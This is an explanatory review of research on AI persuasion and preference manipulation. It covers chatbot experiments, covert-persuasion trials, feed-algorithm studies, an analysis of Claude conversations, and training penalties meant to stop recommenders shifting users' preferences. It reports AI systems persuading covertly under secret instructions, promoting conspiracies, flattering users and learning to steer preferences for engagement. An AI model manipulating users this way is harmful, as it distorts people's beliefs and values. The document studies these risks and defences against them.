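The largest effects come from conversations that researchers set up to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

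AI systems moved participants' opinions on policy by about 14 points compared with the control group in the first two experiments. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers in a later experiment moved them by 6.9. The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

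Much of the effect on opinion seems to have come from changes in belief rather than preference. Across the kinds of persuader, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI system to human writing speed and message length, it made far fewer claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, so people may often have come away with false beliefs. But a large number of claims could also persuade people simply by making a case look strong.

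Experimenters can test for a change of belief by correcting the facts and seeing whether the old view returns. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model substantially raised or lowered their belief in the theory, depending on its instructions. Later corrections reversed the increase.

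### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Outside experiments, few people have conversations designed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

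In one group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same service without these instructions. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

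Velez and colleagues used each person's initial opinion to define which direction counted as persuasion, and a control group to work out how much of the movement the chatbot had caused. The chatbot pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other, so average support might barely have moved even if the chatbot had persuaded everyone. Without a control group, they might have found persuasion where there was none, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

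The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When Velez and colleagues treated one of the questions as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot's effect was 1 percentage point and the open conversation's was 21. The margin of error for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert chatbot may have had no effect on that question.

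Part of the explanation is that covert persuasion rarely happened. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. When the subject did come up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for people who encountered an argument, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

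Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas weeks might have passed between a covert argument and the final survey. Among people who had discussed a relevant subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was larger, at 0.10 standard deviations. This is only suggestive, because people who talk about the economy may differ from those who don't.

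A worse possibility is that many small nudges add up over time. Weekly surveys showed no sign of this, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to nudge them were no more persuaded. But even participants whose chatbot was told to nudge more often averaged only three conversations that mentioned basic income, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of a hundred nudges. It also tested a chatbot following written instructions, not one that had learned from users' reactions which approach works.

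Users of the covert chatbot were more likely than the control group to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has some reason to avoid this kind of influence, although flattery might not put users off in the same way.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, despite its success in them. This is a fair challenge to predictions of dramatic effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones, because nobody could detect a 1-point shift in public opinion without a control group.

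### What happens when a feed is switched on or off

Social media offers evidence about systems that people have already used for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid US users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

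People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans tend to consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party loyalty and hostility between supporters of different parties did not change. Most of these measures concern opinions about current events, although a ranking of political priorities is closer to a preference.

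By contrast, people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one held much the same views afterwards as those who stayed. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after the switch. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that seven weeks with the algorithm increased the share of posts from conservative accounts in a user's chronological feed by 60%.

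This is a problem for using "no system" as a baseline. If people have already used a system for years, taking it away doesn't show what they would have been like without it. An experiment that only switched the algorithm off would have found no effect, and a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found that a chronological feed left political attitudes unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests that such a finding can't rule out earlier influence. However, the asymmetry may also have arisen because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure and that made them easier to influence.

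The experiment also can't show why the algorithm had this effect. The algorithm gave users more conservative posts and more posts that attract likes and comments, but nothing in the results suggests that it had learned to make users easier to please, as the simulated recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment did.

A lasting change in how people use a recommender system may come from a change in the algorithm rather than in their preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial content. Users' engagement remained higher after the campaign ended, and the evidence suggests this was because the recommender had learned from their behaviour during it. Someone who inferred preferences from clicks might conclude that the campaign had changed people's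 tastes, even if the recommender had only become better at matching content to their existing tastes.

### Daily use of chatbots

Longer studies of chatbots mostly measure how people feel about the chatbot or about other people. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used one that remembered earlier conversations, and a third used one with a profile of the user. Over the five days, people changed in how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it. These changes depended more on repeated use than on whether the chatbot was personalised.

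Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so researchers can use the control group to measure the effects of personalisation but not the effects of using a chatbot at all. They can only estimate the latter by comparing how people felt before and after, and some of that change may come from spending five days thinking about relationships and answering surveys about them. This uncertainty affects the finding that seeking advice from AI can influence people's stated willingness to seek it from humans. If that willingness changes permanently, it would be a clear example of a system changing a preference about itself.

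Akbulut and colleagues summarise two other studies that followed people over time. In a randomised trial from 2025, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to form a relationship with it, as AI companions do, and found some effects on users' attachment to it. Letting the chatbot remember past conversations had no effect on social and emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeatedly getting flattering advice from AI can make people less satisfied with their human relationships. This may lead them to prefer a chatbot's company, although lower satisfaction isn't itself a change in whom they would choose to talk to.

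Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favourably than average, so training on these ratings could encourage such conversations.

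The risk to value judgements comes closest to preference change. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about. But Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they had no record of what users valued beforehand and no control group. They measured the potential for harm and found a few cases in which harm had clearly occurred. For example, some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

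Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users gave feedback on. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed or whether different people were giving feedback.

### How long the effects last

Few researchers have gone back to participants after an experiment ended. Besides the studies above, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* followed people for up to 21 days after an AI system argued for or against their political views. The table lists the effects that researchers measured again later.

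| Study | What the conversation changed | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | Policy opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans | Policy opinions | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, indistinguishable from zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | Donations | 21 pence out of £1 | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
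| Velez and colleagues, separate test | Opinions of social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Confidence in political views | Lower | Still lower after up to 21 days |

Effects can therefore last for weeks, and a small part of them for months, but most of the change in policy opinions had disappeared by the time Hackenburg and colleagues asked again. The remaining 1.9 points are not trivial for one conversation that typically lasted about 15 minutes. That is still far from the permanent change that Carroll and colleagues assumed in their theorem about influence incentives.

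But opinions about a policy may be a poor guide to other changes. People who hear one argument go back to their usual friends and news, which may pull them back towards their old views. A feed or a companion chatbot remains part of their lives and can sustain the change, as the newly followed accounts on X probably did. Velez and colleagues had planned to check after four weeks whether the effects on views about basic income had lasted, but dropped the follow-up because the covert effect was so small. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks but not later.

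None of these studies establishes that an AI system has lastingly changed someone's preferences in the strict sense. To establish that, researchers would have to measure what people want several times beforehand, so they could distinguish change from ordinary variation. They would also need a randomly chosen group that doesn't use the system, which gets harder to arrange as more people use AI at work and at home. Finally, they would have to give both groups the same accurate information, to remove differences that come only from beliefs, and ask again months after people had stopped using the system. Each study includes some of these steps, but none includes them all, and the longest controlled exposure to an AI system in these studies lasted eight weeks.

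## How can preference shifts be estimated before deployment and penalised in training?

Experiments on real people measure influence only after it has happened. Before releasing a recommender, a developer would rather predict how it will change its users, and ideally train it not to change them for the worse. In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do both. They use a model trained on records of past users to simulate how people's preferences would develop under the new recommender. During training, they then penalise the recommender for causing changes that depart from a baseline. So far they have tested the method only on simulated users.

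### Inferring preferences from choices

At each step, a recommender shows the user a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues describe an item by a vector *x*, a list of numbers for its features, and the user's preferences at step *t* by a vector *u*ₜ of the same length. The value of the item to the user, which they call engagement, is the dot product of the two:

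u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

Suppose Frank uses a video site where only two features matter, documentary content and celebrity gossip. His preference vector is (1, 0), so a documentary at (1, 0) gives him an engagement of 1 and a gossip video at (0, 1) gives him 0. A negative number in his vector would mean he dislikes that feature.

The site never sees Frank's vector, only which slates it showed him and what he picked. To work back from his choices to his preferences, it needs a choice model, an assumption about how likely a person with given preferences is to pick each item. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model:

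P(pick x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β u · x)

The number β sets how consistently people pick what they like best. If half of a slate is documentaries and half is gossip, Frank picks a documentary 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4.

The estimator itself is a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies language models. It reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have at the next step. The choice model turns these probabilities into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate:

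P(next choice | history, next slate) = Σᵤ P(next choice | u, next slate) × P(u | history)

Training compares the network's prediction with the user's actual choice and adjusts the network to give that choice a higher probability. The training data doesn't include users' preferences, so the network has to infer preferences that would explain their choices. It also has to learn how preferences change, because what a site showed someone last week helps to predict what they pick today. In earlier simulations of this problem, including Kasirzadeh and Evans's, researchers wrote the rules of preference change by hand, whereas this method needs only the choice model to be handwritten.

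### Simulating a recommender that nobody has deployed

With a trained estimator, the developer can try out a new recommender on past users without showing them anything:

1. The network reads a user's record and estimates the user's current preferences.
2. The new recommender produces a slate.
3. The choice model, applied to the estimated preferences, simulates a pick from that slate.
4. The developer's program adds the slate and the pick to the record, as if they had really happened, and returns to the first step.

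Running this many times and averaging gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each future step. The forecast misses shifts that have already happened, because people who have used the site for years start the simulation with preferences that the old recommender helped to form, much as X users kept the accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second procedure, in which one network estimates a user's initial preferences from the user's later choices and another simulates how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

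The penalty compares the user's preferences with those the same user would have under a baseline, so it depends on this second procedure. In the tests, the procedure was somewhat less accurate than ordinary forecasting. It relies on an estimate of the user's initial preferences and loses all other information about their initial state of mind.

### Safe shifts and the distance from them

A forecast that Frank will come to like gossip doesn't settle whether the site should prevent it. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good and bad changes. They list a few "safe shifts", courses of preferences that they trust not to be particularly problematic, and flag whatever departs from them. Their paper uses two:

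- One is the initial-preference baseline, which Carroll and colleagues call "very crude".
- The other is the natural-evolution baseline. Ideally this means a user who can see all the content there is and has time to consider it, but such users don't exist. Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who gets random slates.

The random recommender stands in for the inaction policy because a recommender, unlike an assistant, always has to show something. Random slates serve no aim, but they may not be neutral, since watching random videos could also change a person.

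To measure the departure from a safe shift, Carroll and colleagues take the items the user chose under the new recommender, which they write as π, and score them twice. The distance D is the engagement of those items under the preferences that the recommender induced, minus their engagement under the safe ones:

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^safe ]

Suppose a few months of recommendations have moved Frank's preferences from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), so he now likes gossip more than documentaries. The table shows how much one choice adds to D if the safe preferences are his initial ones.

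| Item Frank picks | Vector | Engagement now | Engagement under initial preferences | Added to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Documentary about a celebrity | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Documentary with a little gossip | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Plain documentary | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

D measures how much better the content suits the changed person than the person the baseline describes. Frank's preferences have changed in the same way in every row, yet D ranges from 0.8 to −0.4 depending on what he watches. An ordinary distance would never be negative, and would be zero only if nothing had changed. A recommender can lower D by leading Frank back to his old tastes, but also by leaving him changed and showing him documentaries anyway. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could easily take its place.

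### Building the penalty into the objective

Write E for the total engagement of the chosen items under the induced preferences, I for their total under the initial preferences and N for their total under the natural ones. The two distances are then E − I and E − N. Subtracting them from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives the penalised objective:

E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁I + ν₂N

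If both weights are one third, the right-hand side is (E + I + N)/3. Dividing by three doesn't change which policy is best, so the recommender in effect maximises E + I + N, a compromise that gives three versions of the user equal weight. Carroll and colleagues used this equal weighting in their experiments.

Suppose random slates would have moved Frank to (0.8, 0.6). A gossip video then scores 0.8 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.4, and a plain documentary scores 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.4. The documentary with a little gossip scores highest of the four items in the table, at about 2.8. Without the penalty, the documentary about a celebrity would have scored highest. This calculation covers only one step, whereas a recommender with a long horizon also accounts for how each slate will change what Frank likes later.

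Under this formula, a heavier penalty isn't always safer. If the weights add up to one, Frank's present engagement drops out of the objective. If both are 0.6, the objective becomes −0.2E + 0.6I + 0.6N, and the recommender gets more reward, other things being equal, when Frank likes its recommendations less. The training pseudocode in the paper's appendix also adds D to the reward, so implementing it as written would reward the recommender for shifting preferences. This is presumably a misprint, because the derivation subtracts D.

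A penalty can also have no effect if the recommender ignores changes in preferences. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) studies a penalty for harmful content rather than for preference shifts. In its model, if users' preferences are fixed, showing them the items they like best both maximises clicks and minimises harm, so the penalty doesn't change the best policy. The penalty can change the best policy only if the recommender takes changing preferences into account. Carroll and colleagues meet this condition by training with simulated users whose preferences change.

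### A test on simulated users

To test whether the estimator recovers people's preferences, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences they already knew. Each preference and each item was a two-dimensional vector of length one, so it can be described as a direction on a circle. Engagement was the cosine of the angle between the user's preference and the item. A user at 130° would give a score of 1 to an item at 130°, 0 to an item at 220° and −1 to an item at 310°. The users' initial preferences were concentrated around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

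These users change according to rules adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. The users move towards preferences they expect will be easy to satisfy, but also give weight to what they like now. They expect future slates to resemble whatever is most common in the current one, so a recommender can shift their preferences by filling their slates with one kind of content.

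Carroll and colleagues also gave the circle two attractors by letting β vary around it, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near a peak choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, most of all at 270°. When shown random slates, users mostly drifted from 130° towards the nearer peak at 80°, but a recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove them to 270°. An item at 270° scores about −0.77 for someone whose preferences are still at 130°.

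Carroll and colleagues used 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, training the estimator on three quarters of them and testing it on the rest. It predicted users' preferences almost as well as exact inference by a program given the true rules for how preferences change. They then used the estimator to simulate users of the random recommender, and its prediction of how preferences would shift across a population of 1,000 was close to the actual shift.

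They next trained four recommenders, at first directly on the simulated users so that errors in the estimator could not affect the results. Two were myopic, counting only the next reward, and two used reinforcement learning with a long horizon. One recommender in each pair was trained with the penalty. The table gives the total scores of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. The last two rows are calculated by subtraction.

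| | Myopic, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under induced preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| D from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
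| D from natural preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning scores highest when judged by users' preferences after it has changed them, and lowest when judged by either baseline. Users with their initial preferences would, on average, have been indifferent to what it led them to choose, and would have mildly disliked it if their preferences had instead developed under random slates. The penalty reverses both results.

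The penalty also reduces the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but few companies that depend on engagement would accept that. However, a company that now uses an unpenalised myopic recommender would lose only about 8% by switching to the penalised long-horizon one. The penalty even increases the myopic recommender's engagement, but Carroll and colleagues consider that recommender's behaviour somewhat arbitrary, because it pursues the penalised objective without looking ahead.

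The D of −0.93 for penalised reinforcement learning is the negative case from Frank's table. Its users chose items that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. By the natural standard, the same recommender's D was slightly positive. With equal weights, it was evidently worth giving up some current engagement to suit preferences that users no longer held.

The penalised recommender scored 16.05 on the sum of the three scores, far above the others. Carroll and colleagues treat this sum as a better stand-in for what is valuable to users than any single score, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it, so the result mainly shows that training worked. Their plots of users' preferences are more informative. Under penalised reinforcement learning, preferences stayed closer to where they had started and to where random slates would have taken them, instead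 of converging on one point. This is good evidence that the penalty affects these simulated users as intended, but it can't show that they are better off, because the simulation has no measure of well-being apart from the three scores.

### When the model of the users is learned as well

In practice, a developer wouldn't know the true rules by which preferences change, and would be reluctant to let a partly trained recommender learn by interacting with customers. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with the learned model in place of the simulated users. They used the model both to train the recommenders and to estimate their scores, and could then compare these estimates with the true scores.

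| Score of chosen items | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under induced preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Under initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Under natural preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum of the three | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalised recommender's true sum was 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. It did only slightly worse when trained on a learned model of the users than when trained on the users themselves. The learned model also ranked the two recommenders correctly.

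The estimates were much less accurate for the unpenalised recommender. Its true score under natural preferences was −1.83, but the learned model estimated 1.48. This made the estimated D from natural preferences about 5.0, when the true figure was 8.2. The gap was even larger for the unpenalised recommender that had trained directly on the users, with an estimated D of 3.5 and a true D of 8.6. The model therefore greatly underestimated the shifts caused by the recommenders that shifted preferences most, probably because they led users into situations that the training data hardly covered. A developer who used the estimates to choose between two candidates would still have chosen well, but one who approved any recommender with an estimated D below 6 would have approved both manipulative ones.

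Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates keep the recommenders in the same order, but the estimates reverse the two penalised ones. The recommender trained directly on the users actually scored higher, at 16.05 to 15.52. Under the learned model's estimates, the one trained against that model scored higher, at 15.15 to 14.87. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if a recommender picks up some of the errors of the model it trains against.

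### What the method takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model because, they argue, it would otherwise be too hard to infer hidden preferences and learn how they change at the same time. Known algorithms for doing both require simple, linear rules of change and a known number of hidden variables, and neither condition holds for real people. The researchers also tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the estimator incorrect values of β around the circle. Its preference estimates remained good, though they got worse as the errors in β grew. A wrong choice model also predicted users' choices less well, so a developer could compare several models and keep the one that predicts best.

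That test changed only β and left the rest of the formula correct. People also click on a video because it is at the top of the page or because a friend sent it, and no value of β captures that. A model can also predict choices well while getting the preferences wrong. Suppose again that a slate is half documentaries and half gossip. Someone with preferences of (1, 0) and a β of 1 picks gossip 27% of the time. Someone with preferences of (0.8, 0.6) and a β of 5 does too, because they like the two almost equally but choose very consistently. Their choices from other slates could distinguish these two people. But Carroll and colleagues concede that different beliefs about a person's preferences can sometimes imply exactly the same choices, and then no amount of choice data would be enough to tell which is right. Their network still estimated preferences well in simulation, partly because of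 how they had it represent them.

The estimator also needs records from varied recommenders, because it has to predict the effects of one that isn't in the records. The simulated records had plenty of this variety. In half of them, the recommender picked its slates at random from a large set, most of which concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time, which is what the random recommender always does. The estimator could therefore learn the natural course of preferences from data that came close to showing it. A real platform's records are full of items it expected people to click on. The platform may have used many algorithms over the years, as Carroll and colleagues hope, but if all of them were designed to get clicks, the records contain little evidence of what happens to people who get random content.

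With real users, nobody can check the estimate against their hidden preferences. A developer could show the new recommender to a small random group and compare the predicted choices with the real ones. A match would be some reason to trust the model, but it would still only test behaviour. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" are whatever explains a person's immediate choices, and that these may not capture long-term preferences. A baseline estimated from Frank's early clicks would have the same problem, as with Alice's burgers, and so would the penalty built on it.

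Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender trained with reinforcement learning would learn to manipulate users. They put the most profitable preferences far from where everyone started and made users' preferences change in a way that a recommender could exploit. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it means the experiment can't show how much manipulation the penalty would prevent on a real site. If a site's users couldn't be exploited in this way, the penalty would still reduce engagement but would prevent little manipulation. Real users also change their minds because they learn things about the world, whereas the simulated users have beliefs only about what the site will show them next.

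### Penalising welcome changes

The method penalises any departure from the safe shifts, including changes that people welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but its execution lacking. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. If a recipe site got him to enjoy them, his new taste would count as a departure from his initial preferences, and probably from his natural ones too, since a random selection of recipes is unlikely to make anyone like mushrooms. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis can show that the site caused the change, but that showing he welcomed it would need information about what he wants his preferences to be.

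Carroll and colleagues raise the same objection. Their list of safe shifts is bound to be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They defend this as deliberate caution, because nobody knows how to define a good shift and current systems in effect assume that shifts do no harm, which is surely wrong as well. They also don't want a recommender to stop people's tastes from changing, as it would if it only minimised the distance to their initial preferences. Combining that distance with the natural baseline and current engagement is a way to hedge between imperfect standards.

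The reply is convincing for evaluation, where a high D is only a reason to look more closely, and a person can review the mushroom recipes and approve them. The reply is weaker for training, because the penalty applies to every simulated user at every step and nobody reviews the cases. A recommender trained this way may never offer the recipes that would have changed someone's mind. How much this matters depends on the product. Many people would accept missing some discoveries in their news feed in exchange for protection against manipulation. But a language course or a fitness app is supposed to change its users' tastes, so penalising those changes would defeat its purpose.

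Giving weight to initial preferences also risks reward lock-in, in which a system holds people to their old preferences, much as the assistants did in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations.

A different baseline could let some of the welcome changes through. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. A pupil whom an AI tutor brings to love algebra would then cause no alarm if a good human tutor would have done the same. Kanwal and Tran also replace the penalty with a limit. At each step *t* they measure the gap between the preferences expected under the system's policy π and those expected under the baseline policy π₀:

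Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

The method then requires that the preference gap Δ(t) never exceed a maximum δ and that its sum over all steps stay within a budget B. A penalty would still allow a system to shift someone's preferences a long way if this brought in enough engagement, but these limits rule that out whatever the gain. Because Δ(t) measures the distance between preferences themselves, a system can't reduce it by serving old tastes to a person whose preferences have changed.

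The formula adds up the gap at every step, so a shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 steps uses as much of the budget as a shift of 1 that lasts ten. A small, permanent change will eventually exhaust any budget, even if the system stops influencing the person after the first day. δ limits the size of the gap rather than the speed of change, as Kanwal and Tran intend it to, so the gap could still open in a single step. And because the formula compares averages, a system that was equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right could show no gap. The formula is a first sketch. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the baseline and the size of the budget open, and they haven't tested the formula on simulated or real data.

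### Real users and language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of Carroll and colleagues' full method on real users, although other researchers have tried parts of it on real data. The closest work is probably *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which uses historical records from two public datasets to estimate how much recommending one item changes the probability that a user likes another.

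A recommender doesn't choose at random who sees an item, which makes the item's effect on users hard to estimate. If people who saw a gossip video later like more gossip, this may be because the site showed it to people who already liked gossip, or because a scandal broke that week. To account for events like the scandal, Cai and colleagues divide the records into short periods and compare users only within a period. To account for existing tastes, they match each user who had already seen the video with a similar user who hadn't. The estimated effect is the difference in how often the two groups like the second item. This estimate is only as good as the matching, since users who look alike in the data may still differ in ways that affected what the site showed them. They also measure only likes and don't try to infer the preferences behind them. They suggest that a site could use such estimates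 to recommend an item less often if it narrows people's interests, but they don't train a recommender with a penalty.

Other work on real data has different aims. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) detects changes in readers' tastes in a dataset of books, such as one reader's sudden loss of interest in children's books, so that recommendations can keep up. A system that does this well will follow a shift whether or not it caused it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a video recommender that used reinforcement learning on a live site, on the premise that today's recommendation shapes tomorrow's user. One improvement raised watch time by 0.85%, but the developers didn't isolate the effect of planning ahead, and the survey concludes that they had not measured how users' preferences formed. Mathematical studies work out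 the long-run consequences of assumed rules for how preferences change. One of these, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), finds that algorithms that push a small set of items make users prefer an ever narrower range. Such results depend on the assumed rules being right, a weakness Carroll and colleagues hoped to avoid by learning the rules from data.

Nobody seems to have published a version of the penalty for language models either, although developers already use one component of it, simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews a growing number of assistants trained with simulated users, which are nearly always other language models playing a role. It also studies how the choice of simulator affects the trained assistant's ability to work with real people. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive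 RL* trains the simulator itself to behave more like real users, so that the assistant has fewer quirks to exploit. Both papers aim to make assistants more capable. A simulator can be good enough for that purpose without changing its mind as people do, but a penalty on preference shifts would need a simulator that does.

The available evidence suggests that applying this method to chatbots will be hard. When Shen and colleagues had language models predict how far a conversation would move someone's opinion, the best predictions were only slightly more accurate than assuming no change. People who talk to a chatbot also don't pick from a slate, so the developer would need a model of how their words reveal what they want. The baseline would have to change too, because a person could at least browse random slates, but a chatbot that replied at random would be useless as a stand-in for having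 no chatbot. A plainer assistant or a search engine might serve instead, but each influences people in its own way.

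## Can the incentive to change preferences be removed instead?

Carroll and colleagues' penalty discourages some kinds of influence, but a recommender's reward still depends on what its users come to want. Suppose a friend gets Frank interested in celebrity gossip. The videos he now picks score badly under his initial preferences, so a penalised recommender can gain by steering him back to documentaries. A developer could instead train the system so that changing Frank's preferences makes no difference to its reward. The system might still change them by accident, but it would gain nothing by pushing them in any direction.

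*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a general method for removing an AI system's incentive to change people's preferences. The method doesn't require anyone to say which preferences are good, or require the system to keep preferences constant.

### Delicate states

The method divides a system's environment into a robust part and a "delicate" part. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and open to deliberate manipulation. Political views are delicate because people don't agree on how to rank them, many would think it wrong to build a ranking into a recommender, and a system that gained from changing them could do a lot of damage. The bandwidth that a video uses is robust because the platform knows what it costs. A state can also be hard to reward for legal reasons. For instance, a trading system's designer may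 not be allowed to reward it for moving an asset's market price.

Removing a system's incentive to control a delicate state makes the system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many different directions.

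The experiment with X's feed is some evidence against this, since the algorithm changed political opinions without any sign that it had learned to. Stability is also hard to establish in general, because no number of harmless accidents can prove that a state is stable.

### Scoring the system as if preferences had gone their own way

Write U(a, θ) for the total reward if the system takes action *a* while the person's preferences follow the course θ. Let θ_a be the course they take after that action, and θ_ā the course they would have taken after some default action ā, such as doing nothing. The two objectives are then

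ordinary: E[ U(a, θ_a) ]

path-specific: E[ U(a, θ_ā) ]

Under the ordinary objective, an action can raise the reward directly or by changing the person's preferences. The path-specific objective counts only the direct effect, because the preferences used for scoring are the same whatever the system does. In a causal influence diagram of this objective, no path from the action to the reward runs through the person's preferences.

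In Bob's case, ten steps of constant exposure to conspiracy theories earned 800 under the real-time objective, and doing nothing earned 100. If the default action is to do nothing, the path-specific objective scores all ten exposures by the preferences of the normal Bob, who gives each one −100. Exposure now earns −1,000 and doing nothing still earns 100, so the best policy is to do nothing. But the method also removes the incentive to cause welcome changes, so Diana's AI trainer would never nudge her off the couch.

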